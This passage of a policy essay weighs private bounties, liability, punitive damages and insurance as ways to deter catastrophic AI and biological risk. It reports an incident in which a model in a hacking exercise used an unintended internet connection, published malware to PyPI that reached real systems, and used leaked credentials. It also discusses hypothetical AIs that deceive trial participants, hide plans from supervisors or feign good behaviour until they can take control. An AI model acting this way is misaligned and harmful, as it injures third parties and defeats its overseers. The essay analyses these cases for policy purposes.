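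Huemer's conclusion depends on his forecast. Bostrom, a philosopher who developed a similar argument at greater length, claims that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction so much easier, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The forecast is speculative, but even the possibility that one person might cause a catastrophe alone is a problem for a purely voluntary system, because an agreement that 99.9% of people sign still leaves 8 million who haven't.

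### Is the enforcer a state under another name?

Supporters of a stateless system could reply that a private network would use force against holdouts if necessary. A network that could find a hidden laboratory, enter it without the owner's consent and overcome armed resistance would be doing what a state does. If it couldn't do those things, it couldn't stop a holdout who didn't need to trade.

Murphy argues that private insurers, unlike a state, could not levy taxes or forbid competitors, and that people could leave an insurer that behaved badly. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, doubts that this competition would last. Protection agencies have to cooperate to settle disputes between their customers, and if they can do that, they may also be able to cooperate to suppress rivals and so become a state again.

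Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, reply that arbitration and collusion are different kinds of cooperation. It is in an agency's own interest to arbitrate, since fighting is expensive, and to break a cartel, since it can win customers by undercutting the others. Cowen and Sutter concede that collusion is harder than arbitration, but answer that the agencies could keep newcomers out by refusing to arbitrate with them. A newcomer whose every dispute might end in a fight would attract few customers.

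Catastrophic risk makes this objection stronger. Diamond dealers who boycott a defaulter can tolerate a few others ignoring the boycott. A network trying to stop a project that could kill millions would have to cut it off from every supplier in the world, and a network with that power could also use it against a competitor or a critic. Customers could not easily leave the network, because it would need to exclude anyone who dealt with outsiders. An honest network might still be better than a bad government, but it would need much the same limits on its power as a government does.

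The stateless side can best reply that governments have holdouts too. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, points out that states can't reliably stop small groups on their own territory from doing things that more than 99% of people oppose. They have even less control abroad. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. States punish such countries largely with sanctions, which are themselves a refusal to trade, and a determined government can endure them.

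This reply shows that a state isn't a complete solution, but a treaty still has an easier task than a private agreement. A private agreement has to restrain every person and firm capable of causing a disaster, while a treaty has to win over fewer than 200 governments, each of which can search buildings and arrest people within its borders, and only some of which could build the technology. Soares therefore turns to an alliance of states despite preferring a voluntary agreement. The alliance would still face the merchant's temptation, because a government that expected advanced AI to give it a lasting advantage over the others might value that advantage more than all its future trade.

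## Could private enforcers find and deter dangerous projects?

Boycotts and treaties cannot restrain a project that nobody has found. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) proposes paying people to detect crimes. He would give most of the work of police, prosecutors and prisons to insurers and bounty hunters. He designed the scheme for ordinary crime, and other writers later applied it to AI.

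Hanson's fine-insured bounty system has three parts. First, everyone must carry insurance against legal penalties, covering at least a few million dollars. Second, courts punish nearly every violation with a fine, and the insurer pays if the client doesn't. The exception is going without insurance, which needs some other severe punishment because an uninsured person may be unable to pay a fine. Third, anyone may investigate a violation, and whoever proves it in court collects a bounty.

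In Hanson's *Who Vouches For You?*, insurers and their clients would settle much of what the law settles now. A client could get a lower premium by accepting a curfew, letting the insurer read his emails, or agreeing to go to prison if a court convicts him. The state would still decide what is illegal, run the courts, and set the fine and the bounty for each offence. Police could no longer quietly overlook a crime by one of their own, because a bounty hunter could earn money by exposing it.

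Under the scheme, a dangerous firm would also have to pay a fine once somebody proved a violation, whereas an ordinary liability insurer pays after an accident. A laboratory that stored a deadly virus without proper containment could therefore face a fine before anyone fell ill.

### What the fine and the bounty are for

Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at *h/p + c*, where *h* is the harm, *p* is the chance of being caught and *c* is the cost of enforcement for each conviction.

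Suppose each illegal dumping of solvent does $300,000 of harm. Hunters prove one dumping in four, and spend an average of $200,000 for each one they prove. The fine is then $300,000 ÷ 0.25 + $200,000, or $1.4 million. A firm that dumps has a one-in-four chance of paying it, so its expected loss is $350,000. This equals the harm plus the average cost of enforcement per dumping.

The fine determines how much prevention is worth to the insurer. If a $100,000 treatment system would prevent one dumping, the insurer has good reason to insist on it. Bounty hunters will keep entering the business until an average conviction costs them about as much as the bounty pays, so a bounty of about $200,000 would support the level of enforcement in this example. The state keeps the other $1.2 million of the fine and can use some of it to compensate victims.

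Becker and Stigler (1974) suggested in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* that private enforcers keep the whole fine, but cover the defendant's legal costs if they lose. Their main concern was bribery. An inspector on a salary gains nothing from a $10,000 fine, so a violator may be able to bribe him with $1,000. An enforcer who would receive the $10,000 himself won't accept a smaller bribe.

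*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) argues that private enforcers can spend too much on catching offenders. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $1,000, or catch one in ten and fine them $10,000. The expected fine is $1,000 either way, but the second policy needs far fewer investigators. A private enforcer who keeps the $10,000 fine, however, will spend up to that much to collect it. If enforcers catch half the offenders, the expected fine rises to $5,000. Someone whose activity is worth $3,000 and does $1,000 of harm will then give it up, and society will have paid for unnecessary investigations. Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and acknowledged that a real one might do worse.

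Paying hunters less than the fine reduces the excess but brings back the incentive for bribes. In the solvent example, a hunter who would get $200,000 from the court could offer to keep quiet for $600,000. The insurer would save $800,000, the hunter would be $400,000 better off, and the firm could go on dumping.

If a bounty is larger than the fine, people can profit by arranging offences. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (2010) gives an English example. A law of 1744 paid ten shillings to anyone who turned in a beggar, while the beggar faced only a few days in a house of correction. Beggars let people catch them in return for a share of the reward.

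Private enforcers may do too little to deter the most harmful activities. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, points out that they earn money only when somebody breaks the law. If the harm is enormous, the state should deter nearly everyone, but then there are few fines to collect. Suppose it costs $50 million a year to watch every laboratory that could make a dangerous virus, and no laboratory can pay a fine of more than $20 million. Private enforcers must then catch at least three violators a year to stay in business. If the threat of fines deters every laboratory, the enforcers go broke and the threat disappears. Polinsky finds that public enforcement is better in such cases even if it is much more expensive.

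Hanson's compulsory insurance would make larger fines collectable, so one conviction could fund more monitoring. But a bounty still pays nothing in a year without violations. To keep bounty hunters watching for a catastrophe that should never happen, the state would probably also have to pay them a retainer or reward them for proving lesser breaches.

### England's private enforcers

Garoupa and Klerman test the theory against the record of private prosecutors in England, which relied on them for centuries. For many minor offences, an informer who won a case typically received half the fine. As the theory predicts, informers often took money to drop cases. The worst offenders were informers with a royal monopoly on enforcing a particular law. Complaints about one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, grew so serious that James I imprisoned him in the Tower of London.

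Competition restrained this kind of blackmail. Where anyone could prosecute, notorious offenders refused to pay an informer because someone else could still take them to court. But this protection depended on several people knowing about the offence, since an informer who was the only one to know could still sell his silence.

In the early thirteenth century, victims settled about 40% of the private prosecutions known as appeals. Judges then began sending settled cases to a jury anyway, so paying off the victim no longer protected the offender. Settlements became less common, but the number of appeals also fell by more than half. Victims received no reward for winning, so many had little reason to prosecute once they could no longer sell a settlement.

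Eighteenth-century London shows how large bounties can go wrong. The state paid rewards for convicting serious criminals, and men known as thief-takers made a business of earning them. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood money and the bloody code*, found that rewards totalling up to £140 encouraged more prosecutions, more convictions on the full charge and more death sentences. But because the rewards were for convictions, some thief-takers found easier ways to earn them than catching criminals.

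Jonathan Wild, who called himself "Thief-catcher General", brought dozens of criminals to justice before his own execution in 1725. He had probably organised many of the thefts himself, according to History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General*. A 1732 pamphlet alleged that another man, John Waller, had sworn false robbery charges against innocent people to collect the rewards. In 1756 a court convicted Stephen Macdaniel and three other thief-takers of conspiring to get two youths to rob one of the four on the highway, according to a report quoted by CarolineLD (2009).

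Landes and Posner expected such frauds to be poor investments, because it is usually easier to prove the truth than a lie. That assumes the accused can afford a defence, and London's defendants were often poor. Hanson's scheme would help here, since an insurer facing a large fine would pay for a proper defence. It would help less against Macdaniel's method, because a youth tempted into a robbery has really committed one, and his insurer would have to prove who put him up to it.

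Hanson's *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* acknowledges that bounty hunters have faked evidence, coerced witnesses and tempted people into crime. He replies that government police have done the same, and that he knows of no evidence that they do it less often. Police can also protect one another, whereas one hunter can earn a bounty by exposing another. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who assumes public officers are honest, but competition among London's thief-takers did not stop Wild from staying in business for years.

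Clubs of potential victims had better incentives. England had no nationwide professional police until the mid-nineteenth century, and victims usually had to prosecute at their own expense. One prosecution in 1829 cost a little over £6, about 70 days' pay for a farm labourer. Much of the benefit went to other people, whom the convicted thief could no longer rob. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (Koyama 2012) describes how property owners responded by forming associations. Members paid subscriptions, and the association helped pay to prosecute anyone who robbed them and rewarded information that led to a conviction. Advertising these rewards in local newspapers also warned thieves.

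Members of the associations wanted fewer thefts, unlike thief-takers, whose income depended on there being thieves to catch. Koyama shows how the associations persuaded people to pay for a benefit they partly shared with non-members. But there are no estimates of the number of crimes in England before the middle of the century, so nobody can say how many the associations prevented. They may also have led some thieves to target people who hadn't joined. And unlike a farmer who has been robbed, the potential victims of a secret virus project don't know about the crime.

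### Rewards for insiders today

American law offers large rewards to insiders who report wrongdoing. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. In the 2024 fiscal year, the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the False Claims Act, including more than $2.4 billion from cases that whistleblowers started.

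Britain has paid informants far less. Its tax authority received 151,763 tip-offs in 2023/24 and paid out £978,256, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Price of Justice* (2024). That averages about £6.45 a tip, though most informants presumably got nothing. Guildhall Chambers notes that we can't judge whether such payments work without knowing how many rewarded tips led to successful cases.

The American recoveries are good evidence that insiders will expose complicated frauds for enough money. They are weaker evidence of deterrence, because a large recovery may mean that whistleblowers are good at finding fraud or that there is a lot of it. Fraud also leaves invoices, bank records and losses the government can count, while a reckless experiment that has not yet gone wrong may leave no comparable evidence.

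### A bounty on dangerous AI research

In April 2023, *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applied Hanson's idea to AI. In its hypothetical example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI, and whoever turns them in gets the money. Someone with a history of buying the chips used to train AI might have to pay more for insurance, as a driver who runs red lights does. The post calls itself a "hare-brained scheme" and says the fine should be much higher.

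A website called Extinction Bounties has since developed the proposal in a series of essays, some unfinished. It would limit the scheme to threats to human survival, such as unsafe AI and engineered pandemics, on the grounds that such powerful enforcement is too harsh for everyday offences. One essay, *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, starts with Hanson's formula. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the formula gives a fine of at least $82 billion, close to the premium that Murphy's figures implied. The essay instead proposes about $1 million per person, which bounty hunters could claim again for each day the work continued. It argues that people able to build frontier AI have other good careers open to them, so a much smaller fine than the formula requires should persuade them to do something else.

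That is plausible for a young researcher choosing a first job, but less so for a rich company that covers its employees' fines. Even if hunters could prove every day's work by a team of 200, the fines would total $73 billion a year, and a developer that valued its chance of winning the race at $250 billion might still go ahead.

The proposal's main strength is that large projects are hard to keep secret. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten employees, it would be only about 10%. A bounty should make every employee more likely to talk. However, a small group of believers in the project may all turn down the money, so the scheme is better at exposing companies than small groups of fanatics.

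The Arkansas version also has a loophole. The whole fine goes to the person who reports the violation, so a team could have a friend report it first and hand the money back. Landes and Posner had noticed this problem with private enforcement in general. Hanson would pay no bounty to people who turn themselves in, and he sets the bounty below the fine, which limits what they can gain by using a friend. In the solvent example, a sham report would recover only $200,000 of the $1.4 million fine. A bounty on AI research therefore needs to be smaller than the fine, even though that gap also makes blackmail profitable.

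### Would anyone recognise a violation?

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical $1,000 bounty for reporting litter. Anyone can recognise a sweet wrapper on the pavement, but "advancing AI" is much vaguer, and two engineers on the same project might disagree about whether they were doing it. A law could instead forbid something measurable, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Insiders could easily recognise a breach, but the rule would miss dangerous work below the limit and punish harmless work above it.

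Wrongful convictions are a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose hunters take 1,000 AI laboratories to court and five have broken the law. If the court convicts 90% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent, it will convict four or five guilty laboratories and about 20 innocent ones. Becker and Stigler's rule that a losing enforcer pays the defendant's costs would discourage weak cases. Hanson, however, suggests that courts might safely accept a lower standard of proof once competing hunters had replaced the police. For rare and technical offences, a lower standard could lead to more wrongful convictions than correct ones.

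Hunters might also let a project become more dangerous before reporting it. A hunter who learns that a laboratory is preparing a forbidden experiment earns nothing by preventing it, but can collect a bounty once the experiment has begun. He has some reason to hurry, since a rival may file first. Hanson would leave prevention mainly to insurers, which lose money when a client offends. For catastrophic risks, it is better to outlaw early steps too, such as buying the equipment without a permit, so that a hunter can collect before the experiment starts.

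Entrapment would be harder to prevent. The LessWrong post presents it as an advantage that hunters might bring outsiders into Arkansas to collect from them. But a hunter who pays a struggling researcher to begin a forbidden project creates the danger that the law was meant to prevent, as Macdaniel's gang did with highway robbery.

### Blackmail, and what insurers would hide

Blackmail is most dangerous when the project itself is very dangerous, because the hunter is paid to stay silent and the work continues. Hanson argues that such deals are hard to make because the insurer can't be sure that no other hunter has the evidence, or that the blackmailer won't demand more money later. The blackmailer may also be bluffing and recording the conversation to use in court. Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.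 Elsewhere he suggests keeping the fine and the bounty close in size, which would make blackmail less profitable but encourage the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner described.

Like the lawyers whom cyber insurers provide after an attack, insurers here might prefer that nobody keep damaging records. One reader of Hanson's blog objected that they would avoid collecting evidence that a hunter could demand, or delete it. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, a short story meant to show how well insurers would police their clients, unintentionally illustrates the problem. An underwriter buys photographs showing that a company has built its plant unsafely. He uses them to warn a scientist who is thinking of working there, but doesn't go public because the proof is incomplete. After the company fails, the underwriter's firm reportedly sells the evidence secretly to the company's founder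 for much more than it paid.

Disclosure rules like those Trout proposes would make this harder, but they would also give clients more reason to hide information from their insurers, who would then be less able to judge the risk.

### Privacy, foreign projects and governments

Hanson says he isn't sure how much access hunters should have to private information. In one version, people choose their own level of privacy and pay for it. Leaving aside enforcement costs, someone whose open records give hunters a 50% chance of proving an offence would be fined twice the harm, while someone whose secrecy cut the chance to 10% would be fined ten times the harm. Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* suggests estimating these chances by occasionally opening all the records in a randomly chosen region and seeing how many more crimes are discovered.

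This gives people a choice, but a wealthy group planning something terrible might gladly pay for secrecy. Even if the scheme covered only extinction risks, hunters might have to inspect many innocent people's computers to find one hidden AI project. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical in which someone spreads a virus that records how people's chips are being used, then sells the results to insurers and hunters. Private investigators might end up watching everyone, as Huemer feared the state would have to.

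The scheme depends on a government willing to enforce it. Extinction Bounties claims that insurance would stop even state-backed projects from escaping fines through sovereign immunity, which protects governments from many lawsuits. But an insurer pays only the fines that a court imposes, and the essay leaves enforcement to local courts. A government that wanted a secret weapons laboratory could exempt it from the law and imprison anyone who reported it. A court in one country also couldn't easily fine a company in another, unless the company had property or staff within the court's reach.

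Bounties could still help find such projects. Because Hanson separates the bounty from the fine, a government or an alliance could reward a foreign scientist for evidence even if it could not fine the laboratory. The scientist would need somewhere safe to go, and taxpayers would have to fund the reward. Other governments would then know about the project but would have to stop it by some means other than a fine.

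## What if the loss is larger than anyone can pay?

A fine or damages award restrains a developer only up to the amount that it and its insurers can pay. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The claims would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

Insurance would run out long before a loss became larger than anyone could pay. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil says that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Trout gives a limit of about $20 billion, which would cover about 2,000. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*, Anthropic, which develops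 the Claude AI models, told investors in its 2026 prospectus that its potential risks are bigger than the insurance industry.

In a worse disaster the courts might stop working, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If so, ordinary liability does not address most of that harm. Several writers have therefore proposed making developers pay earlier, either after a smaller accident or when they take the risk.

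### Hanson's damages for near misses

Hanson's *Foom Liability* deals with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. For this to happen, the system has to find an enormous improvement, its values have to change, and its owners have to miss the danger or fail to act until the system can resist them. Because all of this has to happen, Hanson reasons that there should be many near misses for every such disaster. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, for example, or escape but lack the ability to do much damage. Owners who had to pay heavily for near misses would take precautions that also made the full disaster less likely.

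He would make owners strictly liable, require them to insure, and set the damages at

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose *M*, a fixed addition to the harm, and *F*, a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide scope of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing greatly in its values, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing other people's property, or its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

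Suppose an accident does $1 billion of harm, *M* is $0.1 billion and *F* is 2. The owner owes $1.1 billion with none of the conditions, $17.6 billion with four, and about $282 billion with all eight, which is 14 times the most that insurers could cover by Trout's estimate. With five conditions the owner would already owe $35 billion, so it would have little reason to worry about a sixth. Lowering *F* to 1.4 would cut the bill for eight conditions to about $16 billion, but the bill for four would be only $4.2 billion.

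Courts using the formula don't have to estimate the chance of extinction. Hanson wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk is low and help a lot if it is high. But whoever chooses *M* and *F* is still deciding how seriously to take the risk. The conditions also describe only one kind of catastrophe, and few of them might apply if an obedient AI system helped a terrorist design a virus.

Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a broader group than the victims, which would presumably stop people from trying to become victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, said the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

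### Testing the formula on a real incident

In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in hacking a fictional company. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left a connection open. The model found a document with instructions for the company's employees to install software that didn't exist. It wrote malware, gave it the name of the missing software and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the malware within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

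The table applies Hanson's conditions to the facts in two Anthropic publications, a detailed assessment from September 2026 and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Condition | What happened | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | The model was working on a hacking exercise, not on itself | No |
| Agentic | It took almost 1,900 actions without human direction | Yes |
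| Wide scope of tasks | It wrote malware, opened accounts and looked for cryptocurrency, but all for one exercise | Arguable |
| Intentional deception | It disguised malware as ordinary software, but did not try to hide its actions from Anthropic | Arguable |
| Negligent owner monitoring | Anthropic did not notice the open connection until it reviewed its records in July | Arguable |
| Values changing greatly | Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise | No |
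| Fighting its owners for self-control | It made no attempt to evade oversight | No |
| Stealing non-owner property | It used a security company's leaked credentials to enter a live database | Yes |

*N* could therefore be anything from two to five. Anthropic gives no figure for the harm, but if it was $1 million and *M* and *F* are unchanged, the damages would be $404 million with two conditions met and $3.2 billion with five. In his interview with Filan, Weil calls the formula arbitrary for similar reasons. Hanson meant it to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but many of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil sees no good reason to weight them equally.

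Whether the incident was a near miss depends on which catastrophe we mean. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A more capable system with the same faults could do far more damage. But the incident provides little evidence about foom, because the model wasn't trying to gain power or resist its owners. When researchers reran part of the exercise and told the model unambiguously that it was on the real internet, it never uploaded the malware by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

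The incident also suggests that heavy damages could make near misses harder to find, because a company that might owe $3 billion for what it found would have a strong reason not to look. Anthropic discovered this incident by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The incidents Anthropic reported in July affected three organisations, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic later extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

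A court would also depend heavily on the defendant's account, which can change. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both, and the September assessment concluded that the July report had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

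### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would base punitive damages on an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a trial of a risky new drug, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

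A system may cause several kinds of harm, only some of which have much to do with the catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money. Writing *U* for the expected harm that nobody could pay for, a victim's share is

*S = U × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*CP* is the victim's own compensation and *CT* is the total for all victims. *EP* measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of the catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut the chance of the catastrophe by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of *EP* across all the harm.

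Suppose the hospital system does $20 million of harm by deceiving trial participants and $80 million through billing errors. *EP* is 0.8 for the deception and 0.05 for the billing errors, so the average, weighted by harm, is 0.2. The trial participants then receive $1.6 billion of the $2 billion and the overcharged patients receive $400 million. If the court divided the money in proportion to harm alone, the participants would receive $400 million and the patients $1.6 billion, and the developer would have more reason to fix its billing than to stop its system from deceiving people.

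The $2 billion award has the right deterrent effect only if a near miss was certain. If there was only a 10% chance of one, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil's formula includes this adjustment if *CT* is the harm people should have expected in advance, but he suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system has actually done, which leaves the adjustment out.

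Weil accepts that punitive damages would also be too large for anyone to pay if the risk were very high. If the chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe were 10% instead of 0.2%, the award would be $100 billion even if a near miss were certain. His scheme therefore works best for small chances of enormous harm and is weakest against the most reckless developers.

#### Who would estimate the risk?

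Juries would set the figure after hearing experts for both sides. Weil wants them to estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen it before deployment. Safety testers could help by estimating the chance that a system is able to cause a particular catastrophe and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those estimates were 2% and 10%, the risk from that catastrophe alone would be 0.2%, the figure in Weil's example.

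Weil admits these estimates would be difficult, but points out that a regulator has to judge the same risk, usually earlier and with less evidence. He thinks juries can make large errors without ruining the incentive, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That may be too optimistic for risks nobody has observed, since every jury might hear from the same few experts and so err in the same direction.

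In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to produce erratic estimates that ignore much of the available information. Trout also doubts that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful, because they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

#### The legal obstacles

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most cases of harm from AI. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and the ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to 1. State courts would have to change their rules, and the US Supreme Court would have to accept that the new rules gave defendants fair notice.

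Plaintiffs would probably need strict liability too. Under negligence, they would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. He expects that courts would need persuading before they extended strict liability to software.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. Courts have not adopted their proposal, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to adopt his. Legislatures could make most of the changes more easily and announce them before the first accident. But Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure.

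### Do near misses come first?

Hanson's and Weil's schemes both depend on smaller accidents that share causes with the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing in any deployment. In 10,000 deployments, all four would fail about once and exactly three would fail about 36 times. A developer that had to pay for those 36 near misses would improve its safeguards, which would also make the catastrophe less likely.

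Catastrophes become 11 times as likely if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that something defeats all four safeguards at once, such as a system that behaves well until it is sure it can take control. There are then only about three near misses for each catastrophe. If the developer halves the failure rate of every safeguard, near misses fall by 87% but catastrophes fall by less than 9%.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. To counter this, he would give heavy weight to the link between each injury and the catastrophe. That would help if juries could measure the link, but its strength is probably the hardest number in his formula to estimate.

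He also argues that near misses don't have to be common, or even happen at all, as long as developers expect to pay for them. A developer that expects to be sued over a near miss before any catastrophe has a reason to prevent both. But neither scheme would deter a developer that is confident its system will either work perfectly or kill everyone. Weil doesn't think this is likely, because a system might reveal its aims too early or attempt more than it can do. He accepts that governments would need other tools if near misses turned out to be rare.

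### Paying everyone in advance

Soares proposes collecting the money before any disaster happens. Under his "apocalypse insurance", an AI developer would pay everyone whose life it puts at risk. He compares this to flying, where planes occasionally crash on people below. An airline could in principle pay everyone on the ground a small amount for bearing that risk, and would then save money by building safer planes. The scheme is more like a price on risk than ordinary insurance, and it would work without a near miss or a court that survives the disaster.

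A commenter on Soares's post tried to calculate what AI companies would owe for the risk of an AI apocalypse. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, had put the chance of one before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its annual output, or about $2,000 trillion. That makes the expected loss $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year across all AI companies over the 77 years to 2100. Each person on Earth would receive about $12 a year.

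This estimate is calculated from an old forecast and depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk were 10%, the bill would be about $2.6 trillion a year. The commenter left out the value of human life. Counting each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, instead of counting economic output, would bring the bill to about $4 trillion a year even at the original 0.38% risk.

There is no agreed way to choose the probability, because there is no record of past extinctions to consult and experts disagree widely. Soares suggests using large prediction markets, but a trader who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings. By the commenter's arithmetic, even someone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, so a guess that small might force a university laboratory to close.

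Some people might also refuse to accept the risk at any price. Another commenter was willing to take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that no payment would be enough if they already had $50 million. If everyone had to consent, one such person could stop a project. A government could instead set a price for everybody, as it does when it forces landowners to sell land for a road, but then it would impose the risk on people who had refused it.

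Few developers could pay these sums in cash. Soares would let them pay partly with a share of the value their technology creates, although he sees problems with this. One commenter imagined a developer that planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. It could pay by raising humanity's share from 90% to 91%. The extra 1% would nominally be worth far more than $100 billion, but the developer would give up nothing today and the danger would be the same. The commenter also worried that insisting on cash might block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

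### A state indemnity priced by experts

A government could charge AI developers for the risk of a global disaster without having to compensate 8 billion people. In a 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the state cover developers' liability for AI disasters that private insurers can't handle. Any developer that trained models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

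A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely they are. If the experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion. If they lowered their estimate to 0.02% because of a new safety method, the fee for the next run would fall to $200 million.

The experts would include the developers, who know most about their own systems but want low fees. Trout would encourage honesty with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. It pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If respondents predict on average that 25% of the group will call a risk high, but 40% do, those who called it high earn a bonus. Someone who believes the risk is high tends to take that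 belief as a sign that others share it, and so expects the group to underestimate how common the view is. That person therefore expects to earn most by answering honestly.

The method works only if people expect most other respondents to be honest. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colluded, and possibly ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. The survey also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if every expert misunderstood how a catastrophe would begin, they could all answer honestly and still set the wrong fee. The money can be collected even if there are no near misses, but the experts would then have little chance to discover their mistakes.

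The cost of a disaster might be easier to estimate than its probability. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes a similar exercise for AI. The exercise would help estimate how much a disaster might cost, but not how often to expect one.

Weil and Trout disagree about whether anyone can price the risk in advance. Weil supports taxing carbon emissions, because every ton does about the same damage, but he thinks one AI system may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. He would wait for a failure to reveal more about the risk before pricing it. Trout believes a survey could find out what developers already know about the risk without making them reveal their secrets. He also suggests basing the AI fee on computing power. He faults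 the government's old indemnity for nuclear reactors because it charged by a plant's maximum power output, so owners could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully. A fee based on computing power would have the same weakness unless the survey took account of each developer's safety practices.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with larger government contributions for projects that several developers support. The usual formula sets total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, whereas a project with a single $4 million contribution would receive no government money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, but a developer could exploit it by pretending to be several contributors.

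The state could pay for many disasters that would bankrupt an insurer, but Trout acknowledges that no government could pay damages for extinction. The promise of compensation would then be worthless. The fee would still have discouraged the developer from taking the risk, because the developer would have paid it in advance.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might benefit if the idea caught on.) Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a specified disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it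 back when the bond ended. Because the money is set aside in advance, the payout would not depend on the developer's solvency.

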